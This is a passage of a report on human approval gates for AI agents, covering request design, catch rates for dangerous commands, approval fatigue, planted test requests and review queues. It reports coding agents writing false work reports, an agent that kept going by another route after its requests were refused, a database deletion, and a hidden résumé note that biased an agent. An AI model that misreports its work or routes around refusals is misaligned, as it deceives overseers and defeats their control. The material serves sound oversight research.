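The limits matter most when the approver is independent of the task, as a good approver should be, because they won't have seen the instructions. The request should quote the instructions word for word, since a paraphrase could drop the phrase "that no team needs". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Approvers can judge whether a request fits only if they know the task.

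The gate should take the exact action from the saved call and translate any codes in it. In the PocketOS deletion, the target appeared as an identifier that few people would have recognised as the production database. A gate can look up the identifier and display the volume's name, owner and environment. It should also expand wildcards (symbols that match many names at once). A command to delete everything beginning with "log" might remove a folder called "logistics" along with old log files, so the request should list the matches or at least count them.

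The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions to ask before approving something one did not write. They cover the exact target, wildcards, reversibility, whether the output could expose a credential, and whether a read-only operation could supply the same information. The example request contains the answers to the first three. The last question is easy to forget and often useful. In the example, a read-only look at the file list might show whether anyone needs the disk.

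The approver also needs good ways to answer. The approval screen in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a "modify" button that opens the action's arguments for editing, so an approver could add a backup, for example. The gate must then save the edited call and recalculate its consequence, or the approver would be relying on a description of the original call.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, as the last two buttons in the example do. For a refusal of the whole approach to work, the gate has to turn it into a rule and enforce it, because an agent might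 overlook a written message.

### Previews and signs of reversibility

For many actions, the clearest description is a preview. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. Their trust in the agent was lowest for the email task, and their wish for it to ask first was strongest, averaging 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some students regretted that the agent had sent the email without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. The study did not test whether previews help people catch errors, but an approver can hardly judge an email without seeing its full text, recipients and attachments.

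A before-and-after comparison works well for edits. For a database change, the request can show how many rows the command would alter and a few examples of the old and new values. For a change to access rights, "3 people can read the payroll now; 214 could read it afterwards" is clearer than the name of a permission group.

Software can produce some comparisons by carrying out the action without making it final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user could let `setup.py` run and then see which files it had modified, deleted or renamed. If the script had added an attacker's key to the list of authorized login keys, the user would see it in the comparison and could discard all the changes.

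In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect their own changes noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in storage for the user to accept or reject, so the user would still have had to spot the damage. The method also works only for changes to files. Reading a secret can't be reversed, so the system asks before an agent opens a protected file. It also can't hold back a payment that the agent has already sent through a bank.

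When software cannot try the action safely, it can predict the result. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that agents simulate several possible courses of action and show people the likely risks and trade-offs of each before they commit to one. This could help an approver choose between deleting a disk and archiving it. But if the agent wrongly treats the disk as unused, its simulation will probably show that deleting it is harmless. The request should label predicted effects as predictions and list them separately from effects that the software has observed.

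The request should also state whether the action can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a colour code, with green for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo and red for those that are irreversible. Colours are quick to read but omit a lot of detail. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also name the recovery mechanism, and the request should give the deadline for using it. The gate should get this information from the service that stores the data, since an agent's claim that a backup exists may be a guess.

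### The agent's own account

It is easiest to have the agent write the approval request, but an agent that misunderstands a situation will usually describe it wrongly too. The storage agent asks to delete the disk because it has concluded that nobody uses it, so it will describe the disk as unused in its summary.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but it was the previous version that had passed the health check. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place.

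Unlike these reports on finished work, an approval request concerns a future action, but it often depends on claims about earlier steps. If the storage agent writes "backup complete, safe to delete", the approver needs to know whether the backup is of this volume and whether someone can restore it. The gate can check both with the storage provider and show the result beside the agent's statement.

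An automated check could flag unsupported claims before a person reads them. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in a test. When they simply asked the same model to look for them, it found only 60%.

Hossain and colleagues' software records the agent's actual calls and tracks which files the agent made from which others, rather than relying on the agent's account. In a separate test without human participants, it detected 107 of 120 harmful requests and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless ones. It detected 95% of the requests that were visibly wrong on their own and 86% of those that were wrong because of earlier steps. When part of the record was missing, the detection rate for the latter group fell to 64%.

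A missed violation could be worse than a blank space, because the approver may read a confident statement that leaves out the danger. The software returned "unknown" for 6 of the 13 harmful requests it failed to detect, so the approver could at least see that something was missing. Participants in the four-screen experiment saw only correct consequence statements, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a wrong one.

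### Clear screens and false confidence

A clearer screen can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new layout for checking answers that an agent had found on the web. It listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of the task, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged some answers with this layout and others with the standard one.

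| | Standard layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. All three comparisons are imprecise because there were so few participants. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is still a concern for designers of approval screens, because a confident approver has less reason to ask a colleague.

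The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. In an earlier study by the same group, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The storage agent's process would also seem reasonable, because checking access records is a sensible way to look for unused disks, but those records can't show that finance needs this one in April.

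Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a yellow question mark for missing information and a red cross for information that contradicted a requirement, because participants in that earlier study had wanted to know which problem they were looking at. An approval request also needs to show when information is missing, which a green tick would hide. "No record that finance uses this disk" means that someone should ask finance, while "finance has confirmed that it doesn't use this disk" answers the question.

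People given more to inspect may still not inspect the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and examined outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. For the storage volume, the missing evidence is an answer from the finance team. A gate could keep the approve button inactive until the approver records that answer and the name of the person who gave it.

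## How often do people catch dangerous actions?

People catch most harmful requests when judging requests is their whole task and many of the requests are harmful, but far fewer when a single dangerous request appears during other work. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

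The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the software could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the software alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people and software tended to miss the same commands, much as pairs of nurses tend to miss the same errors. People might do better or worse in a product that combined the two, because they would see fewer prompts and a different mix.

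The testers' catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but testers who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so part of the fall may be due to them making up more of the group at later prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the coding agent that contains the automated reviewer. It published them when announcing that automated review would become the default on most of its plans, though it still recommends in the same article that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison accepts that constant prompts cause fatigue, but points out that the software missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden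 instructions.

The testers had nothing to lose, since the code and the machines were not theirs. Someone who believes a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command they would refuse at work. Other features of the experiment probably made detection easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request to delete the finance team's disk looks like routine maintenance. The rate at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

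The experiment also did not measure how often testers blocked safe commands. Every planted command was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Researchers with no product to sell also found that few people noticed attacks, though in a different setting. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation. Participants were not told that the study was about security. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, although 75.3% had said they were confident they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a deception,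 not whether they refused a prompt, so their result supports Anthropic's figure only in a general way.

### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants refused 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative of the four screens. That was more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

| Experiment | What participants were doing | Harmful share of requests | Catch rate |
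|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Judging requests | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | Judging requests | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising an agent | 39% | 59.6% |

Hossain and colleagues asked participants to act as reviewers and gave them two practice trials. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and participants had no work of their own to finish. Because half of the requests were harmful, a participant who approved the first few had good reason to be suspicious of the next. Harmful requests were also common in Yan's study. The experiments also used different screens and tested different kinds of harm, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from any one cause.

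Research on visual search suggests that people will miss a much larger share of harmful requests when such requests are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in a series of images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

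Specialists make the same mistake in their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers rose only from about 0.3% of cases to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to see some. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

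People seem to demand more evidence before raising an alarm when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) assembled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe a consistent finding in earlier research that when targets are rare, people distinguish them from other items about as well but are more reluctant to report one.

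This reluctance is sensible if both kinds of mistake cost about the same. With *p* again as the chance of harm, *L* as the loss and *F* as the cost of a wrongful refusal, refusing is cheaper on average when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *L*)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful requests look like this one than harmless requests do. If *F* equals *L*, the threshold is 1 when half of the requests are harmful and 999 when one in a thousand is. For the production volume discussed earlier, however, *L* is $500,000. If a postponed clean-up costs $100, the threshold is only about 0.2, even though just one deletion in a thousand is harmful. The approver should release the deletion only if the request looks at least five times more typical of a harmless deletion than of a harmful one. An approver who has learned from hundreds of harmless requests to demand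 strong evidence of danger has learned the wrong rule for this one.

Experience can make approvers more reluctant to flag dangerous actions. Caruso and colleagues describe several earlier experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Approvers get similar feedback whenever they approve an action and nothing bad happens.

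Approvers may also miss dangerous actions because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses in attention. A better decision rule would not prevent misses of this kind.

### Long sessions and approval fatigue

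Rarity can make even a fresh approver miss a dangerous request, whereas approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests.

Psychologists have studied a related decline since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional signals over long periods. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that detection fell after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

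Unlike Mackworth's signals, permission prompts stay on the screen until someone answers them, so his results apply better to a person watching an agent's live activity than to one answering requests. His results are still a reason to doubt that a company can fix a weak gate by reminding approvers to be careful.

Prescribing software in hospitals is a closer comparison. It warns doctors about possible problems, and they usually dismiss the warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The first was that too many alerts at once overload clinicians, and the second was that clinicians gradually become less sensitive to the same alert over time.

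The records supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. These are correlations between clinicians, so differences in their patients may explain part of the pattern. If overload is also the main problem for people who approve agents' actions, removing repeated and uninformative prompts should help more than redesigning familiar ones to look new.

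Developers report similar habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, fatigue over routine prompts would matter less, but the 5% catch rate late in Anthropic's sessions suggests that many people no longer notice when a request is dangerous.

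Some users turn off approval prompts for some or all actions, and their catch rate for those actions is zero. Zhong and colleagues say people use automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules would let an agent run any Python program.

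### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. The contrast suggests that people engage more with plans. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and they seldom have such a reason to refuse a command that lists a folder.

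A high approval rate may also mean only that most requests are harmless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful refusal rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − *h* × *c* − (1 − *h*) × *w*

A manager cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether users are catching harmful requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 96.9% if they catch every harmful request and 97.0% if they catch none.

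Medical alerts illustrate the same difficulty. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions in 2020, or 92.2%. Doctors are right to override many alerts. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen those drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts.

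Other reviews found more mistakes. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous. One study in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The researchers had to examine individual cases to tell which overrides were appropriate.

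In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic tried this kind of measurement on Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

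These figures come from real work, which is an advantage over the experiment with paid testers. But Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two modes at random. Users who follow its advice to review production changes themselves would do their riskiest work under manual approval, which would raise the harm rate there even if they reviewed well. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data. If the safety systems flagged harmless automated sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the automated rate would look lower even if the reviewer made no difference. The comparison is consistent with automated review preventing more harm, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to the reviewer.

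### Testing a gate with planted requests

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting known harmful requests among the real ones. Airports do this with X-ray images. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), software in many countries projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and tells screeners at once when they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. Evans and colleagues suggest using their planted X-rays as a routine audit in the same way.

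People who know the system should write the planted requests for an approval gate, perhaps from past incidents, and agree in advance that each one should be refused. The storage team might plant a request to delete a disk whose file list includes recent accounts. Each request should reach the usual approver on the usual screen at an unpredictable time. The organisation should also plant some harmless requests that look unusual, to measure wrongful refusals. If an approver asks a colleague for advice, the log should record this separately from an approval or a refusal. A request that times out should not count as a catch, because nobody judged it.

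Approving a planted request must not trigger a real action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a failed test becomes an incident if it can change production. The safest design has no executable call behind the planted request, as in Anthropic's experiment. Approvers should know that tests take place, but not when. They should learn the result immediately, so that they can correct any mistake and don't alert the finance team about a deletion that was never going to happen.

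Planting test cases may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target and feedback helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary trials. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A company that plants only deletions may therefore make its approvers better at spotting deletions but not fraudulent payments. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, so planting is not necessarily better than adding a second reviewer.

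If planting requests does raise detection, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate without planting. Evans and colleagues limited this problem by adding cases slowly. A company can do the same by keeping planted requests to about 1% of the total, or it can plant more and continue indefinitely to keep detection higher.

Planted requests test the approver and the approval screen, but not whether an agent could get around the gate. Undercover tests at airports cover more of the system. In 2017 investigators tried to carry mock weapons through American checkpoints, and a source put the checkpoints' failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to Fortune (2017). The screeners, their equipment and their procedures all contributed to the failures.

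Such tests are useful only if someone acts on the results. *Aviation Security*, the public version of a January 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the airport security agency had improved its undercover tests but still needed to address the weaknesses they exposed. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the agency had gone five months without responding to another classified audit.

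### How many planted requests are enough?

To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

*n* = 3.84 × *c* × (1 − *c*) / *m*²

planted harmful requests. An organisation with no idea of its catch rate should assume 50%, which gives the largest number.

| Expected catch rate | Requests for ±10 points | Requests for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 46 | 181 |
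| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 75.8% | 71 | 282 |

About 100 planted requests are therefore enough for a usable estimate if the results are independent. Results from the same approver are usually similar, which raises the number of requests needed. With ten requests per approver and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the 97 requests in the table become about 183. It is therefore better to spread the requests across many approvers, with only a few for each.

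A smaller test can still reveal a bad gate. If approvers catch 3 of 20 planted requests, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 5% to 36%, so they almost certainly miss most dangerous requests. Showing that a gate is good takes more evidence. If approvers catch all 30 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that it is below 1%.

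Ten planted requests are too few to rank individual approvers. Someone who catches 8 of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. An organisation comparing two approval screens needs about 93 planted requests for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 70%.

If 1% of requests are planted, a gate that handles 10,000 requests a month produces 100 results in a month. A gate that handles 200 produces only two a month and would take about four years to reach 97. A gate that handles only ten production deletions a month cannot use this method without making harmful requests much more common than they really are. Its owners can instead run a separate drill, in which approvers judge a batch of requests in one sitting, but they should expect the drill to overstate how well approvers perform in normal work, as the laboratory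 session did for the radiologists.

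## How much delay does approval add?

Approval usually delays an agent for much longer than it takes someone to read the request. In the invented approval record for the storage volume, the agent asked at 10:02 and the deletion ran at 14:34, 272 minutes later. Nair did not open the request for the first 269 minutes, then spent two minutes on it.

### The parts of the delay

Approval delay has four parts. First, the approver has to notice the request, which takes seconds if a phone rings and hours if an email arrives overnight. Second, the request waits until the approver is free. Third, the approver reads the request and decides. Fourth, the work has to resume. The software reloads the paused run and checks the target again, and the agent's user may have to recall where the task left off.

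Nair's record doesn't separate the first two parts, because it doesn't show when she noticed the request. A company that wants shorter delays should log that time too. A louder alert would have helped if she had missed the message, but not if she was in a meeting until 14:30.

Work can be slow to resume even if the software restarts at once. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Eleven had switched to another work task while an agent ran, and they often spent longer on it than they intended. One participant often missed the end of a run even when watching for it. An agent may therefore carry out an approved action within seconds and then sit idle until the user returns.

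### What an interruption costs the approver

An approval request also takes time from the approver's other work. According to research cited in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), software developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during design or security work. *Souffleur* (2026) cites research showing that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert, but finish interrupted work faster, with more stress and effort. This research covers alerts and interruptions in general, so the figures are only a rough guide to approval requests.

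Suppose an engineer who is fixing bugs gets six approval requests a day at scattered times. Reviewing all six takes 12 minutes, and regaining concentration afterward takes another 60 to 90. If the engineer's time costs $120 an hour, each request costs $4 in review time and $20 to $30 in recovery time, so a company that counts only review time will badly underestimate the cost of its approval gate.

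Earlier studies summarised in *Counting the Wait* (2026) found that interruptions between tasks disrupt people less than interruptions in the middle of one. Software could hold a request until the approver finishes a task, but the agent would then wait longer. Someone whose only job is to approve requests has no other work to interrupt, but the company has to pay them even when there are no requests.

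### How waiting grows as the approver gets busier

Several agents often share one approver, so their requests form a queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review of AI output as a queue for a single team and apply a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × *m*

The first factor measures congestion, where *ρ* is the share of the approver's time spent on reviews. The factor is 1 when the approver is busy half the time and 9 when busy 90% of the time. The second factor measures how much review times vary, where *c*² is their variance divided by the square of their average. If every review takes equally long, *c*² is zero and the factor is one half. The last factor, *m*, is the average review time. The formula applies when requests arrive at random, independently of one another.

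Suppose one approver takes two minutes on average to review a request, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. Then *c*² and the second factor both equal 1.

| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

This approver could in theory clear 30 requests an hour, so when 29 arrive each hour there is almost no slack. If several requests arrive close together, a queue forms and takes hours to clear, because new requests come in nearly as fast as the approver can answer the old ones.

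Suppose an agent has a task that takes an hour of work and includes six gated actions. At 27 requests an hour, each action waits 18 minutes and then takes two minutes to review. That adds 120 minutes, so the task takes three hours, although the approver spends only 12 minutes on it. At 15 requests an hour, the same task takes 84 minutes.

A few difficult requests can hold up all the others. If 19 requests in 20 take one minute and the twentieth takes 21, the average is still two minutes, but the average wait at 27 requests an hour rises from 18 minutes to about 52. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI assistance can make work more uneven in this way. In their example, AI drafts reduce the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some drafts contain errors that later take a long time to repair. If 0.6 tasks arrive each hour, the formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes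 without AI drafts and 60 with them. A tool that speeds up routine approvals could also lengthen the queue if the approver has to repair the mistakes it lets through.

Waits are longer still when requests arrive in bursts, as may happen when a company starts all its agents at nine in the morning. For uneven arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use an approximation in which a measure of burstiness replaces the 1 in the second factor. If that measure is 4, the average wait at 27 requests an hour is about 45 minutes.

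The formula overstates the delay in one respect, because an agent waiting for approval usually sends no more requests. Suppose 20 agents share one approver and each needs an approval after every ten minutes of work. The approver clears 30 requests an hour, so each agent gets one and a half approvals an hour. The queue stops growing once most of the agents are in it. On average, five agents are working and 15 are waiting or under review, and each request waits 28 minutes for review.

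### When there is too little time to review

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on careful review as a condition:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of requests in a period, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a short wait. At 29 requests an hour, two-minute reviews take 58 of the approver's 60 minutes, which meets the condition, but the average wait is still 58 minutes.

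If 40 requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to review, the approver has 80 minutes of work per hour. The approver can then leave ten requests unanswered each hour or cut each review to 90 seconds. Leaving requests unanswered is safe if the gate refuses them, but this stops other people's work, and they will complain. Shorter reviews clear the queue at once, and any harm they cause shows up later.

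Patent offices provide some of the best evidence on what happens when reviewers have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 American examiners who decided 1.4 million applications from 2002 to 2012. With each promotion, the Patent Office cut the time it allowed an examiner for an application by 10% to 15%. For an artificial intelligence application, examiners had 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

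As the same examiners rose through the grades, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify. Their grant rate was nearly 8 percentage points higher at the highest grade than at the lowest, with years of experience held constant. In a later version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant nearly 20% fewer patents if every examiner had the most generous time allowance. The additional patents granted under time pressure were of below-average quality, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the higher grant rate.

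Promotions also bring higher pay and, at the upper grades, less supervision, which may explain part of the effect. The rules also differ from those of an approval gate, because a patent examiner must grant an application unless they find a reason to refuse it. But a hurried approver who presses "approve" whenever nothing looks wrong applies the same rule.

Checking less can even be a rational response to a long queue. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer should look closely at an item only if its chance of being wrong exceeds

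*θ* / (*κ* × *K*)

where *θ* is the cost of a minute of review, including the delay to everything else in the queue, *K* is the loss if an error gets through, and *κ* is the rate at which reviewing removes the remaining risk. Congestion raises *θ*, and the threshold rises with it.

The production volume from the earlier examples shows the effect. Its deletion had a 0.1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. If *κ* is 0.5 per minute, each minute of review removes about 39% of the remaining risk, and the model gives these results:

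| Cost of a minute of review | Risk at which checking pays | Best time to spend on this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 1.8 minutes |
| $200 | 0.08% | 27 seconds |
| $300 | 0.12% | None |

The deletion is equally dangerous in all three rows, and only the queue behind it differs. Risky items may also be more common in busy periods. In one calculation by Bartolucci and Vivo, making risky items more common lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so an item with a 20% chance of being wrong would go through unchecked. They derive these results for AI drafts that a reviewer is free to skip. A gate requires a click, but the approver can click without reading the request, so a company that wants careful approvals has to keep the queue short.

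### What software teams have measured

*Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, reports that requiring approval from a board or senior manager outside the team slowed the delivery of changes to live software. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval also led teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which made each release riskier. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, along with automated tests.

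Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a similar finding by Britain's financial regulator. Change advisory boards at financial firms approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none in 2019. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, because engineers may prepare more carefully when they expect a review. But if the board refuses nothing, there is little else to justify the delay.

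Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with much better availability of computer systems, but sending every change to a board was not. All these findings are correlations. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards, which would make the boards look worse than they are. The evidence counts against using approvers who are far from the work and against requiring approval for every change. It has little bearing on asking data owners to approve deleting their own data.

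Code review offers more recent figures on what happens when AI increases the number of requests. It resembles an approval gate because a colleague usually has to accept a change before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

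| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Initially, the slowest tenth of changes that a person reviewed with comments took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours, then fell to about 73 because fewer changes went through careful review, not because reviewing got faster. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, although this measure misses many kinds of defect.

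*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In that data, as teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long and the wait for a first review roughly doubled.

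Approval can take longer without reviewers reading more closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the time to complete a review grew 3.5 times, yet they wrote 22% fewer comments. The most likely explanation is that changes waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them.

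By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that developers in public software projects accepted agents' changes faster than human-written ones in every month observed. A smaller share of the agents' changes got any review, which may explain the difference.

Removing approvals seems to let people produce more, but how much more is uncertain. Anthropic reports that users on its business plans who adopted automated review submit about 25% more code changes. Part of this may reflect who adopts it, since at the company He and colleagues studied, developers who took up AI tools early were submitting far more changes than their colleagues even before they used the tools. More submissions also mean more work for code reviewers, so some of the time saved at the permission prompt may be lost waiting for code review.

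Reducing approval prompts probably saves the most time when nobody is around to answer them. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 pm and found three finished code changes in the morning. With ordinary permission prompts, that agent might have stopped within minutes and waited all night.

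### When waiting itself does harm

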